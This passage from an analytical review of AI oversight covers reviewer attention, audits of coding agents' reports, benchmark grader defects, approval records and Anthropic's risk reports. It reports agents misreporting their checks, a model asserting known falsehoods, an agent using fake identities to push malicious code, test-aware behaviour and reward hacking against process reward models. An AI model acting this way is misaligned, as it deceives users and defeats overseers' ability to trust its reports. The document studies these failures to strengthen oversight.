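People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. Forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at did not reduce it.

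Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which the effect appeared, or was stronger, when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, so people learned to expect nothing. A reviewer of AI work may come to expect the same after months in which nothing they approve causes trouble.

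### Planted errors as a remedy

Airports already use threat-image-projection systems, which insert a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require these systems and use them to find screeners who need more training. If the planted images also made screeners expect more threats, they could directly counteract the low-prevalence effect.

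Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each response. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained at about 2% or less. A single block of extra displays in the middle of the task, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

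In later experiments in the same paper, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards shapes like the planted ones but didn't inspect more items. Planting obviously destructive commands might therefore help reviewers notice other destructive commands but do little to help them catch a subtle mistake in a calculation.

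The planted displays also made up a sixth of the total, which raised the proportion with a target from 10% to 25%. Few organisations would let their reviewers spend a sixth of their time on fake items, and it's unclear how well a smaller share would work.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried in earlier work. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out that realism is a problem even at airports, where planted threats sometimes have visual artefacts or appear in implausible places.

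All of this evidence concerns visual search, which differs from reading an argument or code. The case for planting errors in AI review is therefore stronger as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it. Neely proposes that executives who rely on human oversight should plant known errors, record how many their reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Even if this did not improve reviewers' attention, it would reveal a catch rate of 14%.

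### Accountability and fewer prompts

Making people answerable for their mistakes has had modest effects in these experiments. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Becker and colleagues tested whether filming people would make them search more carefully, and report that it improved detection overall but did not change the gap in detection between rare and common targets. Rewards look somewhat more promising. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

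Bonuses had little effect on people who checked language models. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus had no measurable effect. In the second, some of the freelancers could earn $15 for each right answer. They scored 74–75%, compared with 72–74% for those without that bonus, and they still became more confident in wrong answers after doing research. But a small bonus or a camera is not much like liability for a patient's death, so real accountability may work better.

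Anthropic found that refusals fell as sessions went on. The most natural response is to show people fewer prompts, but the experiment didn't test this, because it didn't assign people to see more or fewer of them. There is suggestive evidence from Claude Code, whose users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or they may just have more opinions about them.

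Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow in which AI agents carried out social-science projects on four datasets and people approved only the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 16 of 100 projects run this way, compared with 72 of 100 run without human approval.

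That is a large improvement, but the workflow also replaced model-written code for data processing and estimation with fixed programs. A further 80 runs suggested that the programs and the human decisions each contributed. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each decision or how they made it, so the experiment can't show whether having fewer decisions made them more careful. Even with human review of methods, 35% of the projects failed the standard for causal claims.

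## Audits of what AI agents say they have verified

People who oversee coding agents rarely follow every command. They usually read a final report, which may say that all tests pass. This implies that the tests ran and passed on the version the agent delivered, which a log of the agent's commands can confirm. The reader also assumes that the tests would have failed if the code had been wrong, but that depends on what the tests contain.

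Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that identifies leap years. The agent assumes that every fourth year is a leap year, which is wrong for 1900, and reports that all tests pass. If the log contains no test command, the report is false. If the agent did test the function, but only on 2023 and 2024, the report is true and an auditor can confirm it from the log. However, those tests could not have exposed the mistake, because the agent chose them using the same wrong rule.

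### Reports that go beyond the record

Some widely used agents reliably run their tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. Agents may check much less while they work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that only 6.2–13.6% of the turns in which agents edited files were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

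Agents often claim more in their reports than their checks established. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Their accuracy figures for two detection methods imply that about a fifth of all individual claims were false or unsupported. Both results cover every kind of claim about the work, not only claims about checks.

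They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In 56 cases (16.5%), the agent treated a real edit or check as proof of something it hadn't tested. For example, an agent repaired a plugin that hung at startup, tested it for 19 milliseconds with a simulated client, and told the user that it should start normally, but it still hung. In another 12 cases, the agent attributed real work or results to the wrong version. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version. This collection contains only claims that a user questioned, so it may underrepresent misreported checks, which are hard to notice without reading the log.

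Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. Four of the nine vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, said that its program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. This can happen without the agent inventing anything, if it edits the code after its last test.

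Developers sometimes publish related rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the card, 4.6% of the new model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The 65.2% rate suggests that the test used situations likely to produce dishonest summaries. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the models than for estimating how often either one misleads users in ordinary work. They may also include summaries that were dishonest about something other than a check.

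New versions do not necessarily improve. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false, if it judged them fairly harmless.

### Ten announced fixes

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked fixes that an agent had announced on AITRAP, a live platform with 19 AI agents. Between 31 August and 12 October 2026, this agent sent the others 179 announcements, which included ten claims that it had made a specific change to a named file. Lei and Lei searched each file for the change and found it in six.

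The four failures don't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that some of the missing fixes may not exist at all. In two cases, the code was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder the search had not covered. In the fourth, it was in a file with the announced name, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own verdict that it was missing. With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 12% to 74%.

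Another of their tests seems to work backwards. It required the file to have been last modified no earlier than the announcement, and three fixes failed it. But if an agent makes a fix and then announces it, the file will be older than the announcement, so a genuine fix fails unless someone edits the file again later. Lei and Lei also run the platform and operate the announcing agent, and they checked only whether the code was present, not whether it worked. The study still shows that the announcements were a poor guide, because anyone who relied on them would have opened the wrong file at least twice.

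### Checking programs that always say no

Agents can also write programs that check other agents' work, for example to decide which attempts earn a reward in training. *VerifierBench* tested 19 models on 222 such assignments, which involved tool calls, customer service, everyday apps and software fixes. The agents saw the instructions and environment. The benchmark then ran their programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, some valid and some not.

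Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. The benchmark's main score adds these two percentages and subtracts 100. If every program returns a verdict, this equals the pass rate for valid solutions minus the pass rate for invalid ones (s − a), so a performative check scores zero. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 62.1. Its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and at most 5.4% of invalid ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was valid by about 12. A rejection reduced those odds to about a third of their original value. For the lenient process reward models, by contrast, rejections were more informative than passes.

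Most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution, which accounted for 88–96% of them in records for nine of the models. In a separate batch, GPT-6 Astra wrote 222 programs under each of four settings, and 68 to 75 programs in each setting rejected every solution. Such programs are performative even though they catch every bad solution, and they can make a model's programs look secure. On tasks judged by the interaction or the resulting state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but they accepted only 23% of valid ones.

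The agents could test their programs before submitting them. The researchers picked out 16 faulty programs to find out why these tests had missed the fault. For eight of them, the only valid solutions the agent had tried were ones the faulty rule happened to allow. One program wrongly rejected changes to certain files, but every valid patch the agent tried edited a different file. Trying invalid patches doesn't expose such a fault, because the program may reject them for the wrong reason.

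In the other eight cases, the agent never saw the program accept a valid solution. The agents admitted this in their final messages, so their reports were honest even though the programs later rejected all 72 valid solutions they received. The 16 cases are examples and don't show how common either pattern is.

The limit on code runs may have contributed. On most tasks outside the tool-call group, the agents could run code 20 times, for exploration and tests combined. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning effort used all 20 runs on 30 of 32 customer-service tasks before it had written any checking program.

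### Tests by a model that did not write the code

A separate tester might avoid the builder's assumptions. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for three small services, along with its own tests. A second copy of the model, which could not see the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote new tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the code. The researchers compared the builder's tests with the new ones by running both on versions of correct reference programs, each with one of 46 faults planted in it.

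The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the second copy's caught 95.4%. Much of the difference came from details that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, to prevent double payments, it had used keys tied to the user, not to the login session. Its tests missed a planted fault in this detail and a similar one elsewhere in all ten trials, while the second copy's tests caught them in six.

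The experiment can't show how many real bugs an independent tester would find, because every program that the builder finished was correct. The second copy also used about 126,000 extra tokens per program, and the researchers showed it faulty versions that its tests had missed so that it could add tests. A builder with the same budget and help might have done as well. GPT-5.5, a tester from another developer, caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests, though it used only about 70,000 tokens. As with the judges that Gorbett and colleagues studied, switching to a different model did not automatically improve the checking.

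Results from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra effort doesn't fully explain why separate checking helps. They tested different ways of checking the work of seven coding models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Asking the agent to recheck its own work before finishing raised accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. When the system rejected the agent's first attempt to finish, costs rose to 1.6–1.76 times the baseline. A separate critic that could run its own checks raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points at 1.13–1.25 times the baseline cost. The critic was always the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so its abilities may have mattered as well as its fresh start. The critic's advantage was less clear on software fixes from SWE-bench Verified, where the best form of self-checking did about as well as the best critic.

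Sion and April also found a defect in their own measurement. Their software called every test without arguments, so tests written in a common style that needs arguments failed on every program, even the correct reference. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. If the second copy's tests had decided which programs to release, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 even after the defect was repaired. Sion and April found the defect because a builder refused to change its code and explained why the tests were failing, an explanation that would have been lost if only the verdict had been recorded.

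### Benchmark graders that accept defective work

Agents' results also depend on the programs that grade them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks by running solutions of known quality through them. These included reference solutions with a step missing, corrupted output files, and attempts that did nothing.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
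|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accepted a slightly wrong solution; on 24 more, doing nothing passed the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 gave full marks to a reference fix with a section removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 changed their verdict on identical input; 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
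| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accepted defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accepted defective output |

An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of the τ²-bench tasks, because the right response to these tasks leaves the database unchanged and the grader checked only the database. In Agents' Last Exam, a grader for a survival analysis searched the submitted script for five text patterns and passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers.

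Most of these figures count tasks with at least one confirmed defect, so they aren't false-accept rates for the work agents normally submit. For the 33 τ²-bench tasks that accepted slightly wrong solutions, the audit found that graders rejected, on average, 53% of the solutions that skipped a required step or got one detail wrong.

Checking programs written by models erred in the other direction, by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, programs from the researchers' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. VerifierBench shows the same pattern, though three researchers worked on both papers. A likely reason for the contrast is that benchmark designers can make sure their grader accepts a known solution, whereas the models had no such solution to try.

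### What makes a claim auditable

A log is more useful when the auditor knows what to compare with it. Yang, He and colleagues gave agents' reports and work logs to GPT-6 Astra. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When told to compare each claim with the log, guided by the types of error the team had identified earlier, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team labelled the claims, so some of the improvement may come from teaching the model the team's own standards.

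An auditor can't tell from a log, even a complete one, whether a test was capable of failing, but can investigate by planting a fault and rerunning the test. In the leap-year example, a function that always returned "yes" would fail on 2023, which shows that the tests can catch some faults. But planting that fault wouldn't expose the mistake about 1900. Finding it requires someone to work out the requirements without relying on the agent's code or tests.

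*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with several of these safeguards. One model turns an agent's record into separate claims, which can cite the logged commands that support them. Another works out the requirements from the original task without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce the goal to passing the tests it received. Other models propose, run and review checks on the delivered files. The system saves the checks so others can repeat them, and it never gives a pass based only on the agent's record. Models still interpret the task and review the evidence, so they can miss a requirement or accept a poor check.

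The researchers tested the system on 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded attempts, some successful and some not. The system received credit for ranking a successful attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only scored the transcripts. A tie for first place also counted if it included a successful attempt, so a verifier that gave all five attempts the same verdict would get full credit on every task. Ties may therefore explain part of the system's lead.

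## Records of human sign-off in deployed systems

Many organisations that use AI record how often people approve its work, how long each decision takes and how often people overrule it. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the decisions have real consequences. But few organisations plant errors in live work, so the records seldom show what share of errors people catch.

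### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through without reviewing each command.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous commands users catch. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. One user refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless commands. A second user refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero. An approval rate limits the catch rate only when dangerous commands outnumber refusals. If 6% of the commands were dangerous, users who refused 3% of all commands could catch at most half of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this limit doesn't help here.

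Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything the tool shows them. They review a plan as a whole, whereas permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. But users who ask for a plan may be more careful to begin with. The contrast between plans and prompts is a reason to suspect that users rubber-stamp the prompts, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they miss.

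Settings files are better evidence that users don't value the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. These users have approved commands in advance without seeing them, and the 97% covers only the remaining prompts.

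Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, where a classifier makes the approval decision, in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Actions with a severity of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as seriously harmful. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

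Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, and some developers may choose manual approval because they are working on a production system, where serious harm is easier to cause. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the pipeline flagged all six in each mode, along with 89 other manual sessions and 244 other auto-mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the modes were equally safe. A harmful command in a manual session may also have run without a prompt, under a rule the user had set. The comparison agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers but adds little to it.

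Approving an action without reading it can also lead the classifier to treat a later dangerous action as authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because of an earlier approval of a similar action. The true miss rate may be higher, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and so left out any that nobody noticed.

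### 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 ProPublica reported that PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system at the US health insurer Cigna, let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Courthouse News reports that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

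Time per decision is more informative than an approval rate because it limits how much a reviewer can have examined. At a normal reading speed, 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words. But review time doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If coverage for a procedure depends only on the diagnosis code, the software's rule might be right almost every time, and opening the file would add little. The doctor's signature still wouldn't be evidence that the denials were sound.

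Reviewing every claim properly would have required far more time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as a constraint. If V items need review, each takes a time L, and reviewers have a total time C, they can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours signing 300,000 denials, at 1.2 seconds each. If a proper review takes five minutes, they needed 25,000 hours and spent 0.4% of that. They could have used the 100 hours better by reading 1,200 randomly chosen claims for five minutes each. If 5% of the denials were wrong, that sample would have let them estimate the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, whereas signing all 300,000 gave them no estimate.

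Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025), it also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The courts have not yet settled who is right. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs in one proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, allege that doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, not whether they are true. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on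 some counts. Cigna said PxDx had not processed their claims. The judge also found that none of the six had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that they could amend it.

According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), one of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026. Later that month the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing their arguments over whether the case can be a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. The 1.2-second figure can't show how often the denials were wrong, but Cigna's documents may eventually do so.

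### Overrides and workload

Some public bodies have recorded how often officials overrule a computer. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and job-centre clerks could change the result. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they changed it in fewer than one in 100 cases. As with the 97% in Claude Code, this would be fine if the software were right 99% of the time. But the clerks' explanations included a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, which makes that less likely.

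Patent offices provide stronger evidence, because researchers can examine the quality of the decisions as well as their number. When US examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours per application. Naito cites research showing that they then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things too, but this pattern is what we would expect if a lack of time raised the false-accept rate.

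This pressure may be growing. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed number of reviewers means they can keep up for only 2.6 more years. One month's surge doesn't establish such a growth rate, though, and Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The constraint also matters less where a program can check the work.

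In academic peer review, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Naito describes these as errors that passed peer review, but one in twenty isn't the reviewers' false-accept rate. If one in twenty submissions also had such references, the reviewers accepted these papers as often as the others, so the made-up references made no difference to the verdict. If one in five did, the reviewers accepted these papers at only about a fifth of the rate of the others. (Many reviewers probably don't think that looking up references is their job.)

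A check recorded as human may also have been done by AI. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, which pays contractors to grade its models' answers. The news site 404 Media reported that several of these contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An organisation that counts an AI's verdict as an independent human check will overestimate how much the check adds, especially if the AI grader and the model it grades share blind spots.

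Human review can work even under pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in July 2026 an open-source maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent that had created fake identities to press for the code's approval. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

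### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities (2018), an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the system decides. Oversight must be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

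The requirement of authority is meant to prevent idle checks, and the requirement to consider the data is meant to prevent uninformative ones. Neither requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of wrong decisions. A reviewer who opened every file and overruled 5% of decisions at random would leave a record of both attention and influence, even though their verdicts would be unrelated to whether the decisions were right.

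In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a loan officer at the end of the process therefore doesn't automatically take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

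For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Working separately prevents one reviewer from copying the other. But if both see the same suggested match, they may still make the same mistake, so the second check adds less than it appears to.

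These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act provides for fines, so McClune goes too far in complaining that nobody says how anyone will enforce this oversight. McClune's complaint that nobody says exactly how companies should provide it is more justified. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but no article requires a similar figure for the people who oversee it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since training in AI didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed recommendations.

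### Can a required reviewer do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they can be harmful as well as ineffective. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, as studies of automation bias had already suggested, and that the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate. A government agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. It can then adopt a system it might otherwise have had to reject, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

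Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The evidence for the first objection has grown since 2022, though it doesn't show that people always fail. The second is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. If they would have dropped the flawed system, the rule did harm. If they would have used it with no human involvement, even a reviewer who caught 14% of its errors would have helped, provided the agency didn't relax its other safeguards in return.

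The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing a process down and protecting the dignity of the person affected. A reviewer could do some of these well while missing most errors. This is a good reason to keep people involved in, say, a decision to cut someone's benefits, but it doesn't support an agency's claim that the reviewer protects against mistakes. Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do.

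Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that don't depend on trusting them. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and make some decisions collectively, and others would oversee them. Like Green, Laux moves the burden from the individual to the institution. His proposal could still fail if the second set of overseers only checked that the first had signed.

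A more practical reply is that weak oversight is acceptable if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that where mistakes cause severe harm, what matters is the total number of failures. If an AI system halves the error rate but triples the number of decisions, failures rise by 50%. This warning is fair, but a full comparison would also include the benefit of the additional decisions.

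Green's demand for evidence seems right whichever side is right about legitimacy. An agency could meet much of that demand by planting errors during a pilot and publishing the share that reviewers caught, as Neely proposed for companies.

### A company's own safety claims

AI companies also sign off on the safety of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low". It also reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier. The earlier rating had apparently passed the company's own review while the classifier was incomplete.

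The *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude's specific criticisms could be useful because people can check them. Its approval is much weaker evidence, since a seriously misaligned model would also have reason to approve the assessment.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also believed, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the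 public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It is consistent to accept the conclusion and doubt the methods, because a claim can be probable without having passed a severe test. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would produce the same results as a safe one. METR's agreement also holds only for a limited time. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, each more capable model weakens the argument, even if every safeguard stays in place.

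The terms of the review affect how much readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't know whether the reviewers softened their criticism to avoid it. But this review was critical on the points that matter most, so the veto didn't reduce it to a formality.

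METR had much more access for two documents published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it described what was missing. The greater access probably made METR's verdict better informed, but it left outsiders less able to check it.

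METR can at least reach unfavorable conclusions in its reviews. Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research very low, and METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. When METR published the review in May 2026, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

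## How training comes to reward the appearance of checking

People rubber-stamp work because careful reading takes time and rarely turns up a problem. Language models can learn to do something similar in training, without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning makes a behavior more common when it earns more reward. If the reward depends on how thorough an answer looks, writing "I have double-checked this" can earn nearly as much as actually checking.

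Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right. It can answer without checking, add a sentence that claims a check, or really check its work and say so. A real check repairs a tenth of the wrong answers, which raises accuracy to 73%. A model judge passes 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, but it passes 85% of wrong ones if the text mentions a check. If a pass or a right answer earns 1, the average rewards are:

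| What the model does | Outcome reward | Reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without checking | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Only claims to have checked | 0.700 | 0.920 |
| Checks and says so | 0.730 | 0.923 |

With the judge, claiming a check adds 0.045 to the reward, and carrying it out adds only another 0.003. If developers penalised length and the extra text of a real check lowered the reward by 0.005, the bare claim would earn the most. With an outcome reward, the real check would still earn more. The claim is also easier to reinforce, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and writing a sentence is much easier than finding an error.

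An outcome reward neither rewards nor penalizes a claim to have checked. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes everything in the above-average attempts more likely and everything in the below-average ones less likely, including any idle "let me double-check". If the phrase is as common in wrong attempts as in right ones, these effects roughly cancel out. An outcome reward also gives no credit for a real check that confirms a right answer, since the answer would have earned full reward anyway. When checks use up a limited budget, an outcome reward can even make them worse. This happened in the tiny multiplication models that Yu and colleagues trained, which came to accept most wrong steps.

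### High scores for wrong solutions

Tiwari and colleagues, who had tested PRMs on edited solutions, also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PRM scores as its only reward. They used GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME and tracked both the PRM's scores and the share of right answers.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork, the model learned to write elaborate solutions that were still wrong. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems.

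To find out how much of the gain came from wording, the researchers took the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not practised on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The model's solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after, but the rephrased versions scored only 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered a Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the drop is probably not just a side effect of rewording.

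Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content because it survived rephrasing. But surviving rephrasing doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because the number of steps and the kinds of formulas in a solution would survive too. Accuracy had also barely changed on the problems the model trained on. So 43% is probably a lower limit on the share of the gain that came from appearance.

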